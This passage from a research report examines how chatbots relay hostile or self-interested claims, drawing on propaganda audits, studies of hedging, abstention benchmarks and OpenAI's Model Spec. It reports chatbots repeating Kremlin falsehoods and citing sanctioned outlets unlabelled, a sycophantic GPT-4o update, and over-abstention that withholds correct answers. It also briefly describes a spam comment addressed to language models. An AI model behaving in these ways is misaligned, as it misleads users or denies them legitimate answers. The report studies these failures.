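NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a slightly lower rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026. Its ten false claims were about controversial news in general, so this wasn't a straight retest of the Pravda claims. The rate is also close to that in the NPR test, where chatbots failed to debunk claims about a quarter of the time. NPR said in its headline that the chatbots did "surprisingly well", while NewsGuard has called similar results concerning. NPR and NewsGuard disagree more about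 what to expect of chatbots than about how they performed.

*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) summarises the newest study, which the pair published in December in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work suggested, even when asked about a narrative the Kremlin is pushing, and less often still when asked general questions about Ukraine. Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they relied on a few questions and manual scoring. They built a system to audit models on a larger scale.

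When the chatbots gave the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time, but in a sizeable share of cases they passed it on without comment.

### Deliberate manipulation or missing information

Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the Pravda links they found to data voids, topics on which a search returns few reliable pages. Of the 34 answers with such links, 14 came from NewsGuard's very specific prompts and 20 from prompts the researchers had matched to obscure Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia. Prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

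This is good evidence against the idea that propaganda has influenced everything the models say about Ukraine. It is weaker evidence against manipulation, because someone has to publish the pages that fill a void. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on niche topics, whereas Pravda copies everything. But a network that republishes millions of articles will end up with the only page on many obscure questions, even if it never chooses its topics.

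A propagandist can also create a void by making something up. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike on Ukraine. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. Until somebody debunked the story, no reliable page could have mentioned him, and several chatbots repeated it as fact. Sadeghi, who edits NewsGuard's work on foreign influence, describes the case in *AI and Data Voids* (2025) and thinks chatbots do worst where reliable coverage is thin. When NewsGuard asked chatbots about the massacre of civilians in Bucha, which reporters had covered in many languages, all but DeepSeek correctly blamed Russia.

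The two sides agree on when chatbots fail, and disagree mainly about how much Russia is responsible. If missing information is the main cause, publishing reliable pages on neglected topics should help, and Wack and his colleagues found that fact-checks may greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data. But fact-checks will always come too late if propagandists can invent new names and events faster than anyone can debunk them.

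Languages with little journalism may have more of these gaps. Sadeghi points to tests in which chatbots were particularly likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) studied larger languages and found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian.

A newly announced data theft also creates a data void. For the first few days, almost everything online about the hospital's 4 million records will come from the gang's post or from sites that copied it.

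### Repeating, citing and identifying

Audits often merge three outcomes: the chatbot repeats a falsehood, it cites a hostile outlet, or it fails to tell the user who is behind the outlet. Any of these can happen without the others. In April 2026, Claude told Marchl and colleagues that 450 Ukrainians die every month trying to cross the river Tisza to escape the draft, which is false. It cited a Pravda site and a 2024 article from RT, a Russian state outlet. The RT article said that 45 men had died crossing the river, and this was accurate at the time. A user who distrusted the Kremlin's own outlet and ignored that link would have missed the evidence that Claude was wrong. (The article did contain a different falsehood, about Ukrainian military deaths.)

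The ISD study *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) measured only citations. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about five topics related to the war in Ukraine and collected 300 answers. Nearly 18% of the answers cited outlets that the Russian state runs, controls or is linked to. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones such as "Why is Ukraine refusing to end the war?", and 24% for requests for material to support a fixed opinion. Only two links in the study led to the Pravda network.

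Citing a state source is sometimes appropriate. If a user asks what Russia says about the peace talks, a Russian ministry is the best source. It becomes a problem when the user can't tell what the source is. In three languages, ChatGPT supported a list of alleged Ukrainian war crimes with an article on a little-known Azerbaijani website, which it cited next to verified sources. The article was copied from RT, so blocking RT's own site would not have kept it out.

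In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a study of how chatbots handle claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary force, founded it, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. Demos tested five models in three languages on 50 of the foundation's claims, including one that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 52% of responses rejected or debunked the claim in some way. Another 16.6% endorsed it, repeated it uncritically or treated the foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. The remaining 30.9% discussed the topic without telling the user about the sanctioned source.

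These numbers probably make current chatbots look worse than they are. OpenAI said it had since retired the model Demos tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, and had offered it only to developers. Mistral also pointed out that Demos had tested a raw model rather than its finished product. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots play along with leading questions about made-up stories roughly one time in six, but disputes Demos's further claim that Russia designed the websites to fool AI models. The percentages don't settle that dispute because they don't measure Russia's intentions.

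Domestic partisan groups can benefit in the same way. In September 2026, NewsGuard tested seven chatbots on American election questions involving 12 partisan websites that look like local newspapers. One of them, The Alaska Independent, belongs to American Independent Media and is unrelated to the similarly named Juneau Independent, a real local news outlet. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), the chatbots cited at least one such site in 48.2% of the 168 answers, but identified a cited site as partisan in only one. ChatGPT cited them most often (70.8% of its answers) and Grok least (29.2%). In 7.7% of all answers, the text credited only a partisan site.

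NewsGuard built the questions around these sites, so 48.2% isn't an estimate of how often voters come across these sites. The audit also didn't measure whether the cited articles were false. But its result on the third outcome is clear, because almost none of the chatbots' answers identified who was behind the sites.

The table separates the three outcomes for the main audits.

| Audit | Falsehood repeated | Hostile or partisan outlet cited | Outlet not identified |
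| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPR | About a quarter not debunked | At rates similar to search results | Not measured |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 33.6% | 12.4% (Pravda only) | Not measured |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 5% | 8% (Pravda only) | Nearly all answers with a Pravda link |
| ISD (Maristany de las Casas) | Not measured | 18% | Not measured |
| Demos (Nilsson-Julien) | 16.6%, including answers that treated the source as legitimate | No separate figure | 30.9% |
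| NewsGuard, September 2026 (Novaknown) | Not measured | 48.2% | All but one answer with such a link |

In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, 30 of the 34 answers with Pravda links didn't use them to support the false claim. About two-thirds of those 30 warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation. The rest presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one answer explicitly called a Pravda site a source of disinformation. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes chatbots that used Pravda content without mentioning the network's ties to Russia, even though their own source lists included reports proving those ties.

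Merging the outcomes can produce alarming numbers. In March 2026 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, announced that "state-aligned propaganda appeared in 57 percent of responses", according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). The study examined how often chatbots cited state-aligned media, and an answer can cite a source while rejecting its claim.

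The company Forum AI tested four chatbots and found that 90% of their answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Most of the failing answers had some other fault instead, such as a partisan slant or a citation to a foreign state outlet. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter by one of Forum AI's experts, shortened the finding to "wrong 90% of the time", but that figure includes answers with no factual error.

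### Models without web search

The Institute of the Estonian Language, which the Estonian government sponsors, tests models without a search engine. Its 2026 benchmark has 75 questions about 14 Russian propaganda narratives, asked in three languages and with neutral, biased and manipulative wording. An AI judge scores each answer from 1 to 5, where 1 means the answer repeats Russian talking points. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that, of 60 models, Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest and Mistral's were in the bottom third.

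The judge was also a Claude model and could have favoured answers that resembled its own, although disinformation experts at the Estonian organisation Propastop validated it. According to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026), the benchmark measures whether models avoid taking positions on topics that Russia uses in its strategic narratives. A model could therefore lose marks for a true statement that suits Moscow.

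Claude did best on this benchmark in the same spring that NewsGuard found it citing RT and Pravda sites. These results are compatible because a model can learn in training both that Russia says NATO started the war and how to rebut that claim, but it can't have learned about a fake *Le Point* video that appeared after its training ended. For that, it depends on what its search finds. In the NPR test, state-aligned sources appeared more often when Claude failed to debunk the falsehood than when it succeeded. This suggests that a benchmark without web search is a poor guide to how a chatbot will handle new propaganda, though it doesn't prove that the sources misled Claude, since obscure claims would tend to produce both bad sources and bad answers.

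### NewsGuard's commercial interest

NewsGuard ran or helped run many of these audits. It gains if people worry about the problem the audits describe, because it sells remedies for it. It offers AI companies a product called FAILSafe, which supplies data on false claims and the sites that spread them. It also charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that shows its ratings of news sites inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

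This is little reason to doubt NewsGuard's individual examples, because it publishes the questions and answers and others can check the facts. It is more reason to doubt NewsGuard's claims about trends. In May 2026 NewsGuard announced a "sharp increase" in Claude's use of Russian state-affiliated sources, from 4% of answers to typical users' prompts in earlier audits to 15%. The 15% was three answers out of 20. If the true rate had still been 4%, three or more such answers would turn up by chance about one time in 23, or more often because the prompts came in pairs about the same claim. NewsGuard also audits nine other chatbots and might have announced a similar jump in any of them.

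The NPR test is more convincing partly because its result doesn't serve NewsGuard's interests. NewsGuard chose the falsehoods and questioned the chatbots, but NPR scored the answers. The main finding was that chatbots are a better place to ask about propaganda than an ordinary search engine.

### Claims that nobody has settled

The audits that scored accuracy mostly used claims already shown to be false. A chatbot that rejected everything a hostile government said would score very well on them, but it would also reject RT's correct figure for deaths in the Tisza. A fairer test would mix in true claims from the same sources, much as Basta and colleagues did with users' corrections.

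None of these audits asked about ransomware or data breaches, and their methods would need to change for a case like the hospital's. A chatbot can find reporting that establishes who shelled the monastery, but if it looks up the hospital, it will find the gang's claim to have taken 4 million records and no figure from the hospital, which won't say how many were taken. NPR's first test, whether an answer opens with an accurate yes or no, can't be applied to the gang's figure, because nobody outside the gang knows how many records it has.

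## When does hedging inform the reader, and when does it fail?

When a patient asks whether the gang has 4 million records, a chatbot can't honestly answer yes or no, so it has to express its doubt. That hedge informs the patient only if it changes what they believe and lowers belief more for weak claims than for strong ones. Psychologists have spent decades studying how hedges affect belief, mostly using trivia, headlines and invented news reports rather than criminals' claims.

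### Repeated claims and warnings

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read some statements and later judge them alongside new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that weak results often go unpublished, it found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, which is a small effect. For news headlines, the effect was only 0.17 standard deviations.

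The illusory truth effect lasts at least a month, and it grows with repetition. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested 567 people immediately, a day, a week or a month after they first read the statements. At every interval, people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, with average ratings of 4.52 and 4.14. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth kept rising.

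General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference in the studies that Ye and colleagues combined. Cues about particular statements worked much better. When a cue marked a statement as false, people on average rated it as less true than a new one. An exploratory comparison suggests that the type of cue matters:

| Cue that a statement was false | Change in the effect of repetition | Results available |
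| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback after a delay | −1.12 | 7 |
| Immediate feedback | −0.91 | 2 |
| A sign that the source is unreliable | −0.73 | 16 |
| Doubtful wording, such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | 7 |
| A label | 0.04 (not reliable) | 5 |

These figures don't directly show whether "gang claims" in a headline lowers belief. The source cues indicated whether to trust the speaker. In one design, for instance, participants learned that every statement in a female voice was false. "The gang says" doesn't indicate this, and Ye and colleagues didn't analyse plain attribution separately. Their results therefore support "the gang, which has exaggerated before, says" more than "the gang says" alone. Even then, a source cue may help only if readers remember it when they judge the claim.

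### What remains after a correction

A false claim can affect people's reasoning even after they learn that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes the standard test, in which people read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire, and then read that they didn't. After the correction, people rely on the liquids less to explain the fire, but often still more than people who never read about them do. This can happen even when people remember the correction or were warned about the effect, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect*.

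Negative misinformation may keep more of its effect after a correction than positive misinformation does. In an experiment in *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections removed the persuasive effect of positive misinformation but only part of the effect of negative misinformation. The corrections worked equally well on both, but the negative messages had persuaded people more to begin with. If a gang falsely says a hospital lost its patients' records, even a clear correction may leave the hospital with a worse reputation than before.

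### Fact first or claim first

The truth sandwich, which puts the truth before and after a false claim, is based on the assumption that people absorb a correction better if the fact comes first. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) compared fact-first and myth-first corrections in four experiments, but didn't test the complete sandwich.

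| Participants | Material | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 588 US adults | Climate myths | No difference on two of three measures; fact-first did better on the third |
| 1,002 online students | Climate lectures | No difference |
| 99 online workers | Myths about alcohol, flu and other topics | No difference |
| 197 undergraduates, tested one or three weeks later | The same myths | Myth-first did slightly better |

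Putting the fact first did better on only one question, which asked how many climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. The correction gave the figure as 97%. People who read the fact first answered 89% on average, and those who read the myth first answered 77%. In the last two experiments, where some topics had no correction, every format lowered belief in the myths. The order seems to matter much less than whether the correction explains what is true.

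Participants in these experiments generally had the whole correction to read, so the results are not evidence against putting the facts first for people who read only the opening lines.

### When an AI system sounds unsure

Hedges from an AI system can help people reject its mistakes. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people could accept or reject what an AI partner told them. The researchers added hedges to exactly the 36 turns on which it was wrong. Acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns barely changed.

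The researchers knew which turns were wrong, but a model usually doesn't. In another condition, the system hedged when its own measured uncertainty was high, and 69% of the hedged turns were mistakes. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% for hedged mistakes and from 87% to 49% for hedged correct turns. People also accepted slightly more of the unhedged mistakes, perhaps because the hedges elsewhere made plain statements seem more reliable. None of the differences in this condition was statistically significant, so they only suggest the harm a misplaced hedge might do.

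### Three standards for a model's hedge

Many recent studies compare a model's wording with its own confidence and call a close match faithful. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, split each answer into separate assertions. A second model rates how decisive the wording of each one is, from 0 to 1. The researchers then put the same question to the first model 20 more times, and the share of new answers that agree with an assertion is the model's confidence in it. For an answer with N assertions, the score is

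faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) averages scores within each band of confidence and then across the bands, to prevent a model that is usually confident from scoring well by always sounding confident. On the final scale, 1 is perfect, 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence, and 0 means the wording is the reverse of what it should be.

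Wording should also match accuracy, so answers with "probably" should be right more often than answers with "possibly". The remaining standard is the strength of the sources, which SmoothScore used for research reports. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, observe that models tend to answer even when their evidence is insufficient. They fine-tuned a model to adjust its confidence to the evidence it had been given, including which pieces were present.

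In the hospital example, a sentence can meet some of these standards and fail another. Suppose a chatbot finds one snippet that has lost its attribution, and writes, "The gang copied 4 million patient records." It would give the same figure if asked 20 more times, because it would read the same snippet. Its confidence and decisiveness are both 1, so its faithfulness is a perfect 1. If the gang later turns out to have the whole database, the sentence was also accurate, but the gang's word was the only support for it when the chatbot wrote it.

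"The gang may have copied 4 million patient records" would have fitted the evidence better, but if that wording has a decisiveness of 0.4, its faithfulness is also only 0.4, because the model was sure of the number. Training a model on faithfulness alone could therefore teach it to repeat a gang's figure firmly. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue for faithfulness as a goal, but only for questions with clear answers, and they set contested claims aside.

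A model's confidence can also far exceed its accuracy in tests. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, gave very hard expert questions to DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small reasoning model. It got 6% of the questions right, but the average decisiveness of its reasoning was 0.68, and its average confidence was between 0.65 and 0.73, depending on the measure.

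### How models score

Without instructions to express uncertainty, the 16 older models that Liu and colleagues tested had average faithfulness scores between 0.36 and 0.54, about what random hedging would produce. GPT-4o-Mini scored 0.45 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.41. Both often used confident wording for uncertain answers. Using the best of several simple instructions for each set of questions raised their scores to 0.52 and 0.61. Two techniques for matching confidence to accuracy made the wording much less faithful to the models' confidence. One cut GPT-4o-Mini's score on a set of factual questions from 0.57 to 0.13.

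Newer models still use hedges inconsistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They let each model have its own meaning for words such as "perhaps" and tested only whether that meaning stayed the same. GPT-5's average confidence when it used a hedge predicted its confidence in new sentences with that hedge, with an average error of 0.11 within the same question set and 0.26 on other sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12.

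Most of the models ranked their hedges fairly consistently across sets, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but often little from its choice of hedge.

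*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) gives a more favourable result on one set of questions. The table shows how often a Qwen or Llama model was right when it used each kind of wording.

| Wording | Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| No such phrase | 58.7% | 61.1% |

The phrases were informative when the models used them. But Qwen used none in 67% of its answers, and readers of those answers could do little better than guess.

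Missing hedges are also the main problem in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), where models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers. They hedged 11.1% of their right answers, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. A hedge was therefore useful but weak evidence of an error, roughly doubling the odds that an answer was wrong.

Models express their confidence better as a number than in words. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.067 for GPT-5 and 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.053 for the only human tester. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that GPT-5 and most other leading models expressed confidence poorly in words, although careful prompts helped. The two tests differ in other ways, but together they suggest that models have more information about their own uncertainty than they convey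 in ordinary prose.

### Four ways to hedge badly

A blanket disclaimer doesn't show which parts of an answer are well supported. If a chatbot adds "AI can make mistakes" to every answer, the warning is equally likely to appear on right and wrong ones, so its likelihood ratio is 1. In the hospital example, it would cast the same doubt on the IT incident, which the hospital has confirmed, as on the gang's unconfirmed figure.

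Readers seem to ignore such disclaimers or even find them reassuring. Participants in *The Transparency Trap* (2026) rated how much disclaimers influenced them. The average was 3.24 for AI content, almost the same as for finance and medicine. A banner above AI content scored 3.11, no better than the 3.12 from people who saw no disclaimer. One participant trusted the information more because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits.

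A caveat can be specific and correct but still fail because it comes too late. Meta AI's warning about the fake *Le Point* report came in the sixth paragraph. The experiments on readers don't show that a late correction is weak once someone reads it. Delayed feedback had the largest effect in the table of cues, and myth-first corrections worked about as well as fact-first ones. But people may stop reading before they reach the caveat, or send only the first paragraph to someone else.

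A chatbot can also call a claim "disputed" when the evidence has already disproved it. Suppose an employee asks about 0APT, the gang that invented its victims, and the chatbot calls the gang's claims "disputed". The companies did dispute them, but the answer leaves out that the gang's own logs disproved them. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelling false statements as disputed by fact-checkers had little impact on the illusory truth effect, while the label "false" eliminated it. When they combined results for labels, though, they found no reliable benefit, so even a clear label may need an explanation.

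The opposite mistake is to cast doubt on a well-supported claim. Patients named in the gang's sample files may have confirmed that the files are genuine. If a chatbot still writes that the gang "allegedly" has some patient records, it disregards the best evidence in the case, and a patient may decide not to watch for fraudulent calls.

Too much debunking may have a similar effect. In the last experiment by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, some participants read only corrections of myths about a topic. One to three weeks later, they believed true statements about that topic less than those about a topic they had read nothing about. The researchers caution that the test itself may have produced this result. Still, a chatbot that tells a patient only what the gang got wrong could leave the patient doubting that there was a theft.

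### How "disputed" helps a propagandist

Suppose that, in the earlier example of the market air strike, satellite images, bomb fragments and witnesses make it 95% likely that the ministry's aircraft carried out the strike, and the images rule out the ministry's claim of a gas explosion. A chatbot that calls the gas explosion "disputed" wrongly implies that it is still a plausible explanation. Writing that the aircraft "allegedly" bombed the market also understates how strong the evidence is that they did.

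Together, these errors can make a 95% case look like an even one, which is all that a ministry trying to create confusion needs.

A party can also create a dispute just by denying a claim, so a chatbot that called claims "disputed" whenever two sides disagreed would let any government downgrade any finding with a press release. An extortion gang usually gains less from this, because it needs the victim to believe its threat. A company that wants to hide a real breach could gain a lot, because its denial would lead the chatbot to call a verified theft "disputed".

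A better answer gives the evidence behind the disagreement. "The ministry denies it, but the fragments match a bomb that only its air force uses" reports the denial and gives the reader a reason to doubt it. When the evidence is balanced, "disputed" is a fair description.

### Is more hedging safer?

Abstention, where a model declines to answer, is the extreme form of hedging, and its drawbacks are easier to measure than those of a "perhaps". In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with the option "I abstain from answering". One version included the right answer among the choices. The other replaced it with a wrong answer, so abstaining was the only correct response.

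The table shows five of the models. The abstention rates come directly from the study, and the approximate shares of right and wrong answers follow from its other published scores.

| Model | Right, when possible | Abstained, when a right answer was available | Wrong, when a right answer was available | Abstained, when no right answer was available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 0.2% | 42% | 2.1% |
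| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 6.4% | 38% | 10.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 36.1% | 19% | 46.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31% | 48.5% | 21% | 51.0% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 63.0% | 3% | 74.1% |

Astra's caution let it avoid nearly all the errors Sol made on answerable questions, but it also gave far fewer right answers. Which model is better depends on the use, since a doctor checking a dose might prefer Astra and a student looking for leads might prefer Sol.

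Abstaining more makes a model safer only if it abstains on questions it would otherwise get wrong. Sonnet 5, for example, abstained more often than Fable 5.1 when a right answer was available, yet it gave fewer right answers and slightly more wrong ones. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1.

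No Arctic expert checked the questions, which other models had written from research papers, so some of the "right" answers may be wrong. Wilcox and colleagues also count every abstention on an answerable question as a mistake, which is a little harsh because a model that doesn't know the answer should say so.

A model can sometimes decline more questions while giving almost as many correct answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave descriptions that matched the facts 38.8% of the time. Llama declined more of the remaining questions, so it made things up in 30% of cases, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, which the researchers considered too many to be useful.

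*PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that don't exist. The models that most often declined to answer about these also tended to decline more often on real concepts. Similarly, when asked about new gangs, a model that treats every unfamiliar name as suspect will avoid repeating 0APT's inventions, but it may also tell the next gang's real victims that it can't confirm anything.

A benchmark that counts only errors can reward this behaviour. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calculates a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which is too small to know very much, is close behind at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score (right answers minus wrong ones), at 67. Those two figures imply that it answered about 12% of the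 questions wrongly, which puts its hallucination rate above 50%.

Yona and colleagues estimate how many correct answers a model must withhold to reduce its errors by abstaining. They simulated a model that was wrong 25% of the time. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, it was more confident in the right one 71% of the time. To cut its errors to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Most published methods give the right answer higher confidence in 70% to 85% of such pairs, and even at 85% the model would have to withhold about 28% of its correct answers.

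They recommend hedging instead of abstaining. If a model has 100 answers and each has a 60% chance of being right, abstaining discards about 60 correct answers, while hedging keeps them and warns the user about all 100. But this only helps if the user is willing to act on a hedged answer. In the experiment with the AI partner, hedging correct turns seemed to reduce acceptance by 37 percentage points, a larger drop than from hedging mistaken ones. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also cites earlier research in which hedged language lowered trust and confident language raised it, even for wrong answers. A chatbot that hedges everything may therefore lose readers to a source that sounds more confident, such as the gang's own post.

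## What should a good answer contain, and how can developers get it?

A rule about relaying claims from hostile sources would belong in the documents where developers set out how their models should behave. OpenAI (2025) publishes such a document, the Model Spec, and trains its models to follow it. The October 2025 version contains much of what an answer about the hospital needs, but in separate rules on objectivity, uncertainty, honesty and untrusted text. None of these rules covers how a model should handle a claim that benefits the source making it.

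### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI wants its models to base factual answers on evidence from reliable sources, and it cited this guideline when NPR asked about its propaganda test. Where people disagree, OpenAI wants each view to get attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Under this rule, a model wouldn't give the ministry's claim of a gas explosion as much space as the evidence of bomb fragments. The guideline on reliable sources helps less in the hospital case, because no reliable source has counted the records.

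Models should also express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does. The wording should be more explicit the greater the doubt and the more serious a mistake would be. By default, a model should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages, even though models seem to convey their confidence better in numbers.

The same rule ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A developer who turned this ranking into training rewards would have to choose the gaps between scores carefully. If the outcomes score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, a model scores highest on average by answering confidently when it has a better than even chance of being right and by not answering when its chance is worse, so the rewards never favor hedging. If a confident wrong answer scores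 −6 instead, hedging becomes the best choice when the chance of being right is between 50% and 87.5%.

The ranking works badly for relayed claims, even with sensible gaps, because "The gang says it has 4 million records" is a confident right answer whether or not the gang has them. A chatbot could get full marks by repeating everything on the leak site with correct attribution, without helping the patient decide what to believe.

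The rule on untrusted text is stricter, but it covers instructions rather than factual claims. Web pages and other tool outputs have no authority by default, so a model should treat any instructions in them as information. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model classifying a comment that promotes a cryptocurrency should mark it as spam, even though the comment includes a note to language models that it is "definitely not spam". The rule would stop a gang from using its page to order a chatbot to call the gang trustworthy. But if the page only states that the gang has 4 million records, it contains no instruction, and the rule doesn't specify how far the model should believe it.

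OpenAI comes closest to the problem in an example about why one invented company, Acme, wants to buy another. The approved answer begins "There are reports suggesting" and adds that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI rightly rejects an answer that states Acme's motive as fact and one that dismisses the matter as speculation. But the approved answer doesn't say where the reports came from, so the reader wouldn't find out if the source was a shareholder who wanted to push up the target's price.

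The Model Spec also sets which instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this chain of command the core of the document. The rule on uncertainty is only a "guideline", which context alone can override, so a request for a short and confident summary might be enough to remove the hedges. The honesty rule, which bars models from deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding, is stronger because only an explicit instruction can override it. A rule about attribution would be safer at that level, since dropping "the gang says" can mislead a reader as much as dropping a fact.

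According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a later update to the document, in August 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for the patient who asks, "So are my records among the 4 million?", because the number is an unsupported premise.

When NPR asked companies about its results, an Anthropic spokesperson said that Claude is designed to note when claims are disputed and when sources "carry a particular viewpoint". That is closer to a rule about claimants than OpenAI's line about reliable sources, though a ministry with a weak case would also choose to call it "disputed". Microsoft said it encourages users to review sources for accuracy, but users can't always do that. NPR cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries, mostly because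 the claims had no citation.

### Do models follow written rules?

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, which the Model Spec prohibits. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same kind of reward could lead models to attribute claims less often if users prefer answers that sound certain.

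Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how often OpenAI's models comply with the Model Spec. They used 596 short conversations, each of which tests one clause of the Model Spec and comes with a brief rubric. GPT-5 Thinking read the model's response, the rubric and the Model Spec, then scored compliance from 1 to 7. It scored each response five times, and only a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

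GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. Two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 84% and 87%. Guo and Wolfe didn't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise, so they warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously. The prompts are also simple, everyday ones without tricks, and the grader is itself an OpenAI model. A chatbot that must answer from three copies of a leak-site post faces a harder task than most of these prompts pose. Still, the results suggest a written rule can help if developers also train and test for it.

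### An order for the answer

None of the developers' rules discussed so far set out how to structure an answer about a self-interested claim. Experiments support some parts of the order proposed below, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. The established facts, with the name of whoever established each one
2. The claim, with the claimant's name in the same sentence
3. What the claimant gains if people believe it
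4. Which parts of the claim have support from anyone else
5. What evidence would settle the rest
6. What an affected person can do now

A sentence that directly answers the user's question should come before all of these. Some users will read no further, and others will send only that sentence to a friend, so it must not mislead on its own or contain a figure that a later sentence has to correct.

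An answer should put the facts before the claim mainly for the sake of readers who stop early. In experiments, the order made little difference to people who read the whole correction. The answer should also name the claimant in the same sentence as the claim, because snippets and screenshots often cut a text between sentences and may leave out an attribution placed elsewhere.

Stating what a source gains from a claim helps readers who wouldn't think of it themselves. Few patients know that the total a gang claims is part of its negotiation with the hospital. But a motive alone doesn't show that a claim is false, so the chatbot should also mention the claimant's record, if there is one. "The gang, which has exaggerated before" is more useful than "the gang, which wants money". The chatbot also needs evidence for the motive. If nobody knows who leaked a set of documents, it should say so instead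 of repeating the most popular theory.

The fourth item keeps one verified detail from making the rest of the post seem credible. The fifth replaces vague doubt with a specific missing fact. A patient who knows that a regulator's count would settle the number can recognise the answer when it appears in the news. The disputed part often doesn't change what an affected person should do. A patient should be wary of strange phone calls whether the gang took 40,000 records or 4 million.

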